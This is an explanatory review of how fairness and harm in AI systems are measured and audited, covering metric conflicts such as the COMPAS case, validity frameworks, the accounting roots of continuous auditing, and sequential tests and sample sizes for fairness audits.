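# Automated measurement of ethical properties of AI systems and the feasibility of continuous auditing

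## What it means to measure and audit an ethical property

An ethical property of an AI system is a feature of its behaviour or effects that people judge by a moral or legal norm. Examples include fairness between men and women in hiring and freedom from harmful output in a chatbot. Lawmakers, companies and researchers want to check such properties, preferably cheaply, automatically and continuously. This requires measurement, which turns the property into a number, and auditing, in which somebody compares the number with a standard and answers for the result.

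An organisation cannot observe fairness directly, but it can keep records, such as who applied, who got an interview and what the chatbot wrote. A metric is a fixed rule that turns such observations into a number. To create one, someone must first define what fairness means in the case at hand and then turn that definition into a working procedure, a step researchers call operationalisation. How they do this greatly affects what the metric measures.

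### Two fairness metrics, one set of data

Suppose an employer uses software to choose which job applicants to interview. The employer also knows, perhaps from a later test, which applicants could do the job.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Selected | 300 | 240 |
| Qualified | 400 | 300 |
| Qualified and selected | 280 | 222 |

The statistical parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. If hiring software selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the gap is 6 percentage points against women. The impact ratio, which New York City's audit law for hiring software uses, divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group, which here gives 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80. The same gap lowers the ratio more when selection is rare. A 6-point gap between 90% and 84% gives a ratio of 0.93, while one between 10% and 4% gives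 0.40.

The equal opportunity gap is the same comparison among qualified people only. The software selects 280 of the 400 qualified men, or 70%, and 222 of the 300 qualified women, or 74%, so the gap is 4 percentage points in favour of women.

Both metrics are calculated correctly from the same decisions, but one shows a disadvantage for women and the other a disadvantage for men. The results differ because 40% of the male applicants qualify and only 30% of the female applicants do. Statistical parity counts the effect of that difference against the software, while equal opportunity takes the difference as given by comparing only qualified applicants. Which metric is the better guide depends on why a smaller share of the women qualify and whether the employer's test of who is "qualified" is sound, and the table doesn't show either.

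Correcting one metric can also worsen the other. If the employer selects only 210 of the qualified women, the equal opportunity gap disappears, but women's overall selection rate falls to 22.8% and the impact ratio to 0.76. If it instead adds 60 qualified women, for a total of 300 women selected, statistical parity holds, but 94% of qualified women get an interview, against 70% of qualified men. The employer can close both gaps by selecting 210 qualified women and 90 unqualified ones, but then about 13% of unqualified women get an interview, against about 3% of unqualified men, and that difference would show up in a third metric.

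Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, counted more than six definitions of fairness in the literature they reviewed. Some of these are mutually exclusive, and a system that meets one definition can discriminate more under another. They also note that an auditor who has no data on group membership cannot tell whether a system affects groups differently. Measuring equal opportunity in hiring also requires knowing which rejected applicants were qualified, and employers rarely find that out.

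### Harm prevalence

The second kind of metric counts harm without comparing groups. Prevalence is the share of all outputs, views or conversations that contain a given harm. If reviewers read a random sample of 10,000 chatbot conversations and find that 12 of them encourage self-harm, the estimated prevalence is 0.12%.

The hard part of measuring prevalence is labelling, because a person or a program has to judge whether the harm is present in each item. The result also depends on the denominator. If one of a site's 1,000 posts is harmful, prevalence by posts is 0.1%. If that post draws 50,000 of the site's 1,000,000 views, prevalence by views is 5%. An operator could truthfully publish either figure. Prevalence also doesn't measure how bad each instance is, so twelve crude insults count for as much as twelve sets of instructions for poisoning someone. Mökander and colleagues accordingly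 list severity as a separate object of study, alongside the type and prevalence of a system's effects.

Both kinds of metric can be used to pass or fail a system only when compared with a tolerance, which is the largest gap or harm rate a rule allows. The 6-point gap above passes with a tolerance of 10 points but fails with a tolerance of 5. Somebody has to choose the tolerance, because it can't be calculated from the hiring data.

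### Audits, and how they differ from monitoring

In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) takes his definition of an audit from *Auditing AI* (2026), a book by the Marquand House Collective, a group of scholars with ties to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Under this definition, an audit is a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. This is broad enough to include testing whether a product works as advertised and whether it is fair.

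Mökander and colleagues define ethics-based auditing as a structured process that checks an entity's present or past behaviour for consistency with relevant principles or norms. The entity may be a piece of software, a person or a department. On their account, the organisation brings its own principles or adopts a published set, and the auditor checks only whether its conduct matches them. An organisation could therefore pass an audit against a poor set of principles, as Mökander and colleagues more or less concede when they say that such auditing is not morally good in itself.

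The paper describes several kinds of audit. A functionality audit examines the rationale behind decisions, a code audit examines the program's code, and an impact audit examines how the outputs affect people. The metrics above belong mostly to impact audits, because they measure what the system did and don't require knowledge of how it works inside.

An audit differs from other kinds of checking in that the auditor is independent. Mökander and colleagues say the auditor can be a government body, an outside contractor, an industry association or even a special unit inside the company, provided that it works outside the regular chain of command. Management stays responsible for the system, and the auditor verifies what management claims about it. Diakopoulos similarly prefers the word "evaluation" to "audit" when a product team checks its own product.

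Monitoring is ongoing measurement by the system's own operator, without an auditor's independence. Corporate auditing has long made this distinction. *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring* (2025), a guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), explains it with a model of three "lines". The first line is operational managers, who are responsible for the risks. The second is compliance and risk departments, which challenge the first. Both lines do monitoring. The third is internal audit, which runs its own audits and tests whether the monitoring works. Monitoring and auditing may use the same software and produce the same charts, but they differ in who runs the check and whom that person or team answers to.

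### How continuous auditing arose in accounting

A snapshot audit describes a system at one point in time, and a periodic audit repeats that work at fixed intervals, such as every year. Accountants encountered the limits of both in the 1980s, as companies moved their books into large databases. An auditor who came once a year might examine a transaction months after the computer had processed it, and by then the computer could have repeated an error thousands of times.

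Groomer and Murthy, in *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (1989, reprinted 2018), proposed building "embedded audit modules" into a company's application programs. These modules are sections of code that capture information of interest to an auditor as the programs run. Two years later, Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper described a system that AT&T Bell Laboratories had developed for AT&T's internal auditors. At least at first, it worked from copies of reports that the audited software already produced, without changing that software.

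*The CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) describes a system that extracted figures from reports and placed them in a database on a separate workstation. For telephone billing, these included the number of bills due to go out, the number held back by serious data errors, and the total dollars billed. The system raised an alarm if a figure exceeded its standard. It also checked that figures were consistent with each other. For instance, the dollars billed should equal the value of the invoices received, minus the value of those that failed checks, adjusted for any change in the stock of invoices on hold. Minor alarms went to operating managers and more serious ones to the auditor. Tests that an auditor would once have run yearly could now run daily, and the auditor would eventually need to step in only when something looked wrong, which Vasarhelyi called "audit by exception".

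He acknowledged that setting a sensible alarm threshold requires data on, and experience of, how the system normally behaves, and he thought most organisations probably had neither. Even so, billing was easier to audit than hiring, because part of the standard comes from bookkeeping, which requires the sums to balance. No comparable rule determines how many women a hiring program ought to select.

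Continuous auditing also made it harder for auditors to stay independent. An essay in *Continuous Auditing* (Chan, Chiu and Vasarhelyi, 2018) gives several examples. AT&T's managers wanted the same analyses as the auditors, so the company built a second system on the same technology to serve both. At a large South American bank, internal auditors tracked 18 indicators across more than 1,400 branches every day and emailed regional managers about some of the deviations. These auditors were arguably helping to run the controls they were supposed to judge, and traditional audit thinking holds that an auditor who does this has become part of the control system. The essay argues that the profession needs more flexible ideas of independence, which may be right, although sellers of continuous audits would benefit commercially from that change.

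### From invoices to AI systems

In *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022) extended the idea to AI because a system can comply on the day of the audit and stop complying later. Some systems keep learning after release, and software changes faster than human auditors can work. Change over time in a system's behaviour, its inputs or the population it serves is called drift.

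Minkkinen and colleagues adapted a definition of continuous auditing that Eulerich and Kalinichenko had drawn from the accounting literature in 2018. The original definition describes an electronic support system that automatically audits clearly defined objects against "pre-determined criteria" in nearly real time and reports exceptions to the auditor. Minkkinen and colleagues kept the automatic, real-time auditing, made the AI system the object, and had the software check for consistency with "relevant norms and standards". They then included criteria set in advance among the six tests they applied in a survey of existing audit tools.

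The requirement is partly technical, because a program that runs every night must be told in advance what to compute and what counts as a deviation. In the hiring example, a program can't carry out "check that selection is fair", but it can carry out "compute the impact ratio each night and alert the auditor if it falls below 0.85", which would have raised an alarm. Fixing the criteria beforehand also guards against cheating, since an auditor who picks the metric after seeing the hiring data can report bias against women or bias against men, whichever the client prefers.

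Mökander and colleagues wrote of consistency with "principles or norms". By the same logic as above, Minkkinen and colleagues borrowed the phrase but left out "principles", reasoning that nobody can audit a principle continuously until someone has operationalised it into norms and standards. Leaving it out moves the most contestable part of the work, turning a value into a rule, from the continuous audit to an earlier stage where people have to debate it.

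They worry that if the problem with AI systems is opacity, an automated auditor may have the same problem and would then need an auditor of its own, and so on without end. They therefore advise keeping the auditing system simple. They also expect continuous auditing to suit internal auditors better than external ones, because it needs continuous access.

### What an auditor can see

An auditor's access depends heavily on how an organisation uses AI. The easiest case is a classifier that the organisation runs itself, such as a hiring model on the employer's own computers. The employer can keep the exact version of the model, the applications it processed and the decisions it produced. With permission, an auditor can read the code, rerun the model on last year's applications and see whether the decisions change. The model stays the same until the employer alters it, although the applicants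 may change.

Many organisations now use provider-served models, which they access through another company's service and cannot hold fixed. If the employer sends each application to such a model, its auditor can usually observe only inputs and outputs, which is called black-box access. Diakopoulos treats this access as the bare minimum for an audit and notes that the auditor may need access to more than one company. The provider can also change the model between audits. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study built around a fairness audit of models that screen business ventures, found that providers' promises of advance notice were a poor safeguard, because providers missed the notice periods in both cases it could check.

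Platforms such as social media sites present another problem, because each user sees a different feed, shaped partly by their past behaviour. An outside auditor can create simulated users and record what the platform shows them, or ask real people to donate records of their feeds. Diakopoulos rates donated data higher because it reflects how people actually use the service. With either method, the auditor sees only a small fraction of the traffic. Measuring prevalence by views requires the total number of views, which normally only the operator has.

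For the self-run classifier, the rented model and the platform, the feasibility of continuous auditing depends on whether an automatic metric can measure the property itself, rather than something that is just easy to count. It also depends on how long an audit result stays true.

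## Conceptual analysis: turning a value into a number

Whether an automatic metric can measure an ethical property depends first on what people mean by that property. Political scientists have had this problem for decades with words such as "democracy". *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) describes four levels that lead from such an idea to a number. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts the scheme to generative AI.

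The top level is the background concept, which is everything people mean by a word such as "demeaning", including meanings that conflict. The second level is the systematised concept, an explicit definition that ties the word to observable things. The third level consists of measurement instruments, such as classifiers, instructions for annotators and scoring rules, and the fourth consists of the measurements themselves. Systematisation narrows the background concept to a definition, operationalisation turns the definition into instruments, and application runs the instruments on data. The last process, which Wallach and colleagues call interrogation, checks the validity of the instruments and their results, and can lead to revisions at an earlier level.

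Some concepts hardly need analysis. Adcock and Collier point out that people understand "triangle" in one way, whereas "democracy" has several defensible definitions and "ultimately choices must be made". They also warn against concluding that any definition is acceptable. At any given time people share a rough range of meanings for a word, and a definition of fair hiring as hiring the owner's relatives would be well outside that range.

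### From "demeaning" to a count

Wallach and colleagues follow one example through the whole scheme, measuring how much text that demeans social groups a system built on a language model produces. They start by choosing the groups, for instance women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. This is already a value choice, because the metric will not count harm to anyone else. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that such a list gives other groups a lower priority and may reinforce existing inequities.

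Next they borrow a definition that covers dehumanising or offensive associations and threats to people's sense of security or dignity. It is still too loose for counting, since people differ about what threatens their dignity. So they draw on research in social psychology and sociolinguistics for patterns that a reader can find in a text, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. Deciding which patterns belong on the list is a moral judgement too. In their own industry work, Wallach and colleagues came across a list that omitted calling people with disabilities "inspirational", which someone outside the group could easily take for a compliment.

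Each pattern then gets an indicator, here the number of times it occurs in an output, and the sum of the indicators is the amount of demeaning text. Wallach and colleagues treat the addition as straightforward. The arithmetic is simple, but a plain sum gives a comparison to vermin the same weight as a remark that a group is a bit wooden. The patterns could have different weights, but those weights would need to be justified.

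Operationalising a value requires choosing who labels the texts. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the patterns, members of the targeted groups know what it is like to receive the remarks, and crowdworkers cost less. If these people would label a text differently, hiring only one kind of annotator decides in advance whose labels are used, and that choice may be made for budget reasons. The annotators also need guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and whoever writes the counterexamples decides how borderline cases are labelled.

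Finally, applying the measure requires choosing a population of outputs. A random sample from ordinary use shows how often a typical user would encounter demeaning text, while outputs from people trying to provoke the system show where its defences are weak. The same chatbot could produce very little demeaning text in the first sample and a lot in the second, so the choice has to depend on the reason for measuring. If nobody has used the system yet, developers may have to simulate users, and then they need evidence that the simulated users behave like real ones.

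Wallach and colleagues want to keep systematisation separate from operationalisation so that more people can take part. A person with a disability can object when a written list leaves out a pattern, but would struggle to find the same omission in a classifier. Developers often don't write such a list. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, start from a general definition of a stereotype and leave crowdworkers to decide whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts.

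Such gaps are common. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition or none at all, and slightly under half had no reported evidence or argument that they measured the intended concept. These findings are about documentation, however, and a benchmark with no written justification may still work well, which readers can't determine from its paper.

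### Seven ways to question a metric

Nobody has a list of correct fairness scores to check a fairness metric against, so *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) assembles seven lenses of validity from political science, education and psychology. Each lens supplies a different kind of evidence. Wallach and colleagues use the same seven.

For example, suppose a developer measures a chatbot's fairness by its "warmth gap". A program scores how positive each reply sounds, and the metric is the difference in average score between replies about people with disabilities and replies about everyone else. The right-hand column gives a finding that would count against this metric.

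| Lens | Question | Finding that would expose the warmth gap |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look reasonable? | The warmest replies are full of patronising praise. |
| Content validity | Does the metric cover the whole concept, and only that? | It ignores stereotypes in neutral language. |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with an already validated metric of the same thing? | Trained annotators find many demeaning replies in a week when the gap is zero. |
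| Discriminant validity | Does it differ from metrics of other things? | The gap mostly follows the share of questions about illness. |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that it doesn't include? | Low scores don't help to predict which replies users report as insulting. |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it bear out what people already know about the concept? | An old model notorious for insults gets the better result. |
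| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | The developer closes the gap by making the chatbot cheerful about discrimination. |

Jacobs and Wallach apply the lenses to real systems. Some US healthcare providers use software to pick patients for extra-care programmes, and many of these models used a patient's future costs as a stand-in for the patient's needs. Costs can understate the needs of people with poor access to care, who cost less when they are equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black, the opposite of what US health disparities would suggest. This is a failure of discriminant validity. They also found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in actual health, which is a failure of predictive validity.

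A metric can also fail the easier test of reliability, which is whether it gives similar results when nothing has changed. One New York teacher with over 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Convergent validity can be falsely reassuring, because a crime-risk score that counts arrests as crimes will agree with other scores that have the same flaw.

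A program could do part of this checking. Once somebody supplies the comparison data, it can calculate every night whether the warmth gap still agrees with the annotators or predicts complaints. It can't decide whether the definition leaves out something important or whether the consequences are acceptable. Wallach and colleagues say that there are no definitive answers about how much validity is enough, and that validity has to be checked again whenever a metric moves to a new context. A nightly audit can therefore rely only on validity established for its own setting.

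The lenses are useful for identifying ways a metric might fail, but estimating how badly it fails requires data. For example, the warmth gap has obvious flaws in theory, but it could still track annotators' judgements fairly closely on one company's chatbot.

### When definitions of fairness conflict

Even if every metric is reliable and measures exactly what its designers intended, metrics can still give conflicting results, as the hiring example showed. In many cases, no improvement to the software will resolve the conflict.

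The best-known case is COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants in the US on their risk of committing another crime. Reporters at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups, since similar shares of the Black and white defendants rated high risk went on to reoffend.

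Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how they fit together. For any group, four quantities obey this identity:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- TPR is the true positive rate, the share of reoffenders who get a high-risk label.
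- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people who don't reoffend but get the label anyway.

The identity follows from counting alone. For example, two groups of 1,000 people might have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and a tool might have a PPV and a TPR of 0.8 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffend and have the label | 400 | 160 |
| Have the label | 500 | 200 |
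| Have the label but don't reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| Don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The "high risk" label is equally likely to be correct in both groups and catches the same share of reoffenders, yet a person who won't reoffend is four times as likely to get it in group A. The tool could have a 20% false positive rate in group B too, while still catching 80% of reoffenders. It would then label 160 people in group B who reoffend and 160 who don't, so PPV there would fall to 0.5, compared with 0.8 in group A.

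Chouldechova's data covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the base rate of reoffending was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. At those rates, equal PPV and equal TPR would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants. The actual ratio was larger because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

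She lists three options: letting the false positive rates, the shares of missed reoffenders, or PPV differ between groups. Lowering the Black false positive rate to the white level while keeping PPV equal would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let PPV differ, and finds that even a small difference allows many more combinations of error rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give a probability instead of a label. They considered three conditions:

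- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 0.3, 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. The proof starts from calibration, which makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If x is the average score of people who don't reoffend and y is the average score of those who do, then (1−p)x + py = p, or (1−p)x = p(1−y). Balance requires the same x and y in both groups. With two different values of p, the equation can hold for both only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means the tool gives every reoffender a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0.

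The result doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so a panel of human judges faces the same conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, which says that a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. In practice, the conflict can be too small to matter. With base rates of 30% and 28%, and PPV and TPR again at 0.8, the false positive rates are 8.6% and 7.8%, a difference within most tolerances.

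The base rates are also questionable because the Broward County data record new arrests, not new crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, the error in p differs between groups, and so does the error in every metric that depends on p.

### Why software cannot choose between them

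A program can calculate all these rates every night. Given a weight for each inequality, it can also find the cut-off scores that minimize the weighted total. But somebody has to choose the weights, and the data on defendants can't show that a weight is wrong. A defendant who wouldn't have reoffended but stays in jail because of a high-risk label has reason to care about false positive rates, while a judge who needs "high risk" to mean the same thing for everyone has reason to care about PPV.

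Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an "essentially contested" concept, one with several conflicting meanings that depend on context. They argue that most disputes over fairness metrics are disputes about values, and that conducting them in mathematical terms hides the choice from the people it affects most. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend any of the definitions. If a company had a program survey the public to choose one, someone would still have to decide whom to survey and how to combine the answers. If it asked a language model instead, someone would have to explain why the model's answer should be binding.

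Tracking every metric at once, to avoid choosing between them, suits a published report, where readers can weigh the numbers themselves. It works badly for an automatic alarm. If base rates differ a lot and the tolerances are tight, at least one alarm will always be on, and deciding to ignore it means choosing between the metrics anyway.

Development teams struggle to define fairness long before any audit. In the interviews for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), which covered 26 practitioners, participants said that unclear or conflicting definitions made consistent evaluation difficult. One said that fairness meant different things across the team and that there were no clear metrics.

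Software may be able to help write the definitions. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, tested this on two concepts, hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. One system prompted OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, for a structured definition. The other used several AI agents to review the literature, simulate a discussion among experts, and then draft and criticise a definition. The researchers compared the resulting definitions with ones they extracted by hand from published papers.

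They also measured how far the definitions overlapped by labelling the same texts under two definitions of a concept and trying to predict one set of labels from the other. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement over knowing how common each label is. The scores ran from 0.35 to 0.51 for hate-based rhetoric and from 0.12 to 0.32 for digital empathy, so definitions of the same concept differed substantially in how they classified texts. These scores don't show which definition is better, but an audit's result could depend heavily on which one it used.

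The main weakness of the AI-written definitions was inconsistency. For example, one listed protected characteristics in its definition of a target group, then left some of them out of the categories. Another defined emotional support partly by a search for phrases such as "here for you". A program could run that unambiguous search every night, but it would miss support expressed in other words. The ratings of the definitions are only a rough guide, because they come from two experts, both co-authors, who each spent about 15 hours on one concept. Newer models may well be more consistent, but a consistent definition would still be one of several possible definitions, and Agarwal and colleagues conclude that human judgement "remains essential".

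### Three ways of settling on a definition

People who accept that fairness is contested have suggested several ways of arriving at the definite criteria that a continuous audit needs.

The simplest approach is to define the concept for one context at a time. Context rules out some definitions but usually leaves more than one. Chouldechova sets statistical parity aside for crime prediction, because she finds it hard to justify there, but thinks it can suit hiring and admissions. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) draws on a survey of algorithmic hiring that found 21 fairness metrics in 22 studies. Researchers have reasons to try many metrics, so the number probably overstates how much employers disagree.

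A legislature or regulator can settle how to measure a value by choosing a metric, as New York City did with the impact ratio. If it also sets a tolerance and defines the groups, the criteria are fully definite and a program can check them every night. But they are definite because an authority chose them, so someone who thinks it chose badly will learn little from a passing result. General-purpose chatbots are even harder to assess, since the same model may write job advertisements and comfort the bereaved.

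Another proposal is to let the people affected help write the definition. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 27 people: blind and low-vision people in the UK, and people from the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. They discussed photographs and AI-generated pictures of six objects that mattered to them, including a guide cane and a traditional racing boat. The researchers turned these discussions into six checklists with 48 yes-or-no criteria in total. An image counted as culturally appropriate only if it met every criterion on its list.

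The participants contributed knowledge that was missing from the checklists GPT-4o wrote. Its checklist for a braille notetaker, for example, called for a display with visual feedback, which would be of little use to a blind person. The participants' checklists were also specific enough to apply automatically. When GPT-4o used them to judge images, its judgments matched those of human annotators on 78% to 88% of the images, depending on the object.

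Those percentages overstate how well GPT-4o judged the images, because most of the images were bad. For four of the six objects, a program that rejected every picture would have agreed with the annotators more often than GPT-4o did. The annotators accepted none of the 50 pictures of the racing boat, while GPT-4o accepted 17%. A newer model might do better, and this part of the problem is technical.

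The conceptual problem is that the researchers made the checklists definite by leaving out the most contested criteria, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. Participants disagreed with one another on 33% of the workshop images. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that leaving these criteria out was a value-laden decision. The omission does little harm when it concerns tape on a cane, but the COMPAS dispute is entirely about contested criteria, so a checklist without them could not be used to assess whether the tool was fair. The checklists also apply only to the communities that helped write them, so an audit covering many communities would need many workshops.

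The remaining proposal is to derive the metric from a theory of justice. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, use a principle called fair equality of chances. It divides fairness into the harm or benefit that people receive, the morally arbitrary factors that should make no difference to it, and the morally decisive factors that may justify a difference, such as need, rights or merit. A system h is fair if

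Fʰ(· | s, d) = Fʰ(· | s′, d)

for every d and every pair s and s′. Here F is the distribution of harm or benefit, s and s′ are groups that differ in morally arbitrary ways, and d is a level of the morally decisive factors. In words, among people who are alike in the ways that matter, the chances of harm or benefit must not depend on group.

This formula is precise, but someone must specify the benefit, the arbitrary factor and what counts as morally decisive. For the hiring software, the benefit is an interview and the arbitrary factor is sex. If being qualified is morally decisive, the formula requires equal interview rates for qualified men and women, which is equal opportunity, and also for unqualified men and women. If nothing is morally decisive, it requires statistical parity. The same theory can therefore yield either of the metrics that gave opposite results for the software.

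Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't resolve such disagreements. It is meant to make the assumptions behind each metric explicit. They deliberately made it compatible with many philosophical positions, so it provides no basis for choosing between them. A theory with stronger philosophical commitments would produce more definite criteria, but people who reject the theory wouldn't accept them.

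Even after the blanks in the criteria are filled in, they still need a tolerance, which depends on the stakes. Truong and colleagues suggest that offensive content in 1% of outputs might be acceptable in a general assistant but could make a chatbot unsuitable for mental health support. Determining which factors are decisive can be equally difficult. For example, some people can't afford a paid subscription, which makes it less clearly a fair reason for better service.

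The framework is more useful for analysing existing metrics. Truong and colleagues examined three metrics of stereotyping in generated text. One counts words that set a marginalised group apart from a dominant one, another compares how positive a model's sentences about different groups are, and the third scores the emotional associations of individual words. The metrics use different scales and have no threshold for an acceptable score. All three rest on the assumption that nothing justifies a difference in treatment, although a story about a janitor's day might mention exhaustion because the work is tiring. Truong and colleagues based these criticisms on an analysis of the metrics' definitions and example prompts, which can reveal a doubtful assumption but not how often it leads to a wrong result.

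## Mathematical results: how much data an audit needs and how long its result lasts

Suppose an employer has a program check its hiring software for statistical parity every month. Even if the software is fair, the selection rates of men and women will differ a little each month by chance. A statistical test therefore raises an alarm only if the difference is larger than chance would usually produce. At the conventional 5% level, a fair system causes a false alarm in one test out of 20.

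A 5% false-alarm rate may be acceptable for a yearly audit, but the errors add up with more frequent tests. If every monthly test uses new data, a fair system has about a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year. With daily tests, a false alarm within the year is practically certain. Testing all the data so far, instead of only the latest month's, makes false alarms accumulate more slowly but doesn't stop them. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that anyone who keeps checking an ordinary test as data arrive will eventually reject a true hypothesis.

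An auditor could make each test stricter than the last, for instance by halving the permitted false-alarm rate every month. The total chance of a false alarm then stays below 5%, but by December the permitted rate is about 0.001%, so a bias that began in November would have to be very large to cause an alarm.

### A test that an auditor can check at any time

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, replaced the series of tests with a single sequential test, which an auditor can check after every decision without raising the false alarm rate. They explain it as a game. A sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the software is unfair. Each round goes as follows:

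1. She chooses a number λ between −1 and 1, using only past results. A positive λ is a bet that the software favours men, and a negative λ is a bet that it favours women.
2. She then sees the decisions on one man and one woman. Y0 is 1 if the software selected the man and 0 if it didn't, and Y1 is the same for the woman.
3. She multiplies her wealth by 1 + λ(Y0 − Y1).
4. If her wealth has reached 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level, she declares the software unfair and stops. Otherwise she plays another round.

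With λ = 0.5, her money grows by 50% when the software selects only the man, shrinks by 50% when it selects only the woman, and stays the same when it selects both or neither.

If the software is fair, Y0 − Y1 averages zero, so no bet makes money on average and her expected wealth stays at 1. As long as her wealth can't go below zero, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. The 5% limit therefore applies to the whole life of the system, however often the auditor checks.

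If the software is biased, a sceptic who bets on the bias makes money over time only if her bets are small enough for the size of the gap. In the earlier hiring example, the software selected 30% of men and 24% of women. If she always bet λ = 0.5 there, she would slowly go broke. With λ at about 0.15, her wealth would grow by roughly 0.46% per round and reach 20 after about 660 rounds. She can't know the best λ in advance, so Chugg and colleagues use an algorithm that adjusts it after each result. Learning λ this way takes extra rounds.

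They prove that the expected number of rounds before the test detects a gap Δ is at most of the order of

(1/Δ²) log(1/(Δ²α)).

At α = 0.05, this expression is about 760 for a gap of 0.10 and about 11,000 for a gap of 0.03. The actual numbers may differ by a constant factor, so these figures aren't suitable for planning sample sizes. Still, they show that a gap about a third as large needs about 15 times as much data. In the worst case, no test of this kind can work with much less.

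Chugg and colleagues tried the betting test on credit, census and health insurance data, with models that violated equal opportunity. They compared it with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to see how large a gap chance would produce, repeated on each new batch of data. Without a correction, the permutation test gave far too many false alarms. In the few cases where it was faster than the betting test, it wrongly rejected a fair model more than half the time. With the halving correction, it was usually slower than the betting test. The betting test kept to its permitted error rate, including when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds. They didn't compare it with other sequential tests, so the experiments support sequential testing in general more than this version of it.

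The guarantee extends to drift if the bias lasts. If a gap opens at round n and never again falls below Δ, the expected detection time is at most n plus a term of the same order as before. Chugg and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover a gap that opens and later closes, although in practice the test will detect it if it lasts long enough. A biased hiring round in March might raise the sceptic's wealth from 1 to 8, but she could not expect to win more in April if hiring were fair again. Starting new games at intervals helps detect short episodes of bias, as long as the auditor allows for the extra chances of a false alarm. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses such restarts to monitor credit-risk models.

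### Sample sizes for a gap

For a single audit, the auditor can calculate the sample size beforehand. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for a test at the 5% level that has an 80% chance of detecting a real violation:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84)(σ₁ + σ₂) / (gap − tolerance))²

Here n is the total number of people in both groups, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much the outcome varies within each group. For statistical parity, σ is √(r(1 − r)), where r is the group's selection rate. For equal opportunity, r is the selection rate among qualified people, and σ is √(r(1 − r)/q), where q is the share of the group who qualify. The formula assumes that the auditor splits the sample between the groups in proportion to σ₁ and σ₂. In the hiring example, it gives these results:

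| What the auditor wants to show | Applicants needed |
|---|---|
| A statistical parity gap of 6 points is above zero | 1,700 |
| The same gap is above a tolerance of 5 points | 61,500 |
| An equal opportunity gap of 4 points is above zero | 11,400 |
| An equal opportunity gap of 6 points is above zero | 4,900 |

The example's 2,000 applicants are enough to show that the selection rates differ, but far too few to show that the gap exceeds the 5-point tolerance. The required sample size depends on the distance between the gap and the tolerance, and halving that distance quadruples it. The sequential test also needs more data as the distance shrinks, because its bound depends on the same distance when there is a tolerance.

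Detecting a 6-point gap takes almost three times as many applicants for equal opportunity as for statistical parity, because unqualified applicants contribute nothing to the equal opportunity estimate. For a model that predicts whether people earn over $50,000, Singh and colleagues needed 855 people to detect a 9-point statistical parity gap between Black and white people, and 1,379 to detect an 11-point gap in the rate at which the model recognised high earners. Detecting a 0.3-point gap in another metric would have taken about 847,000 people.

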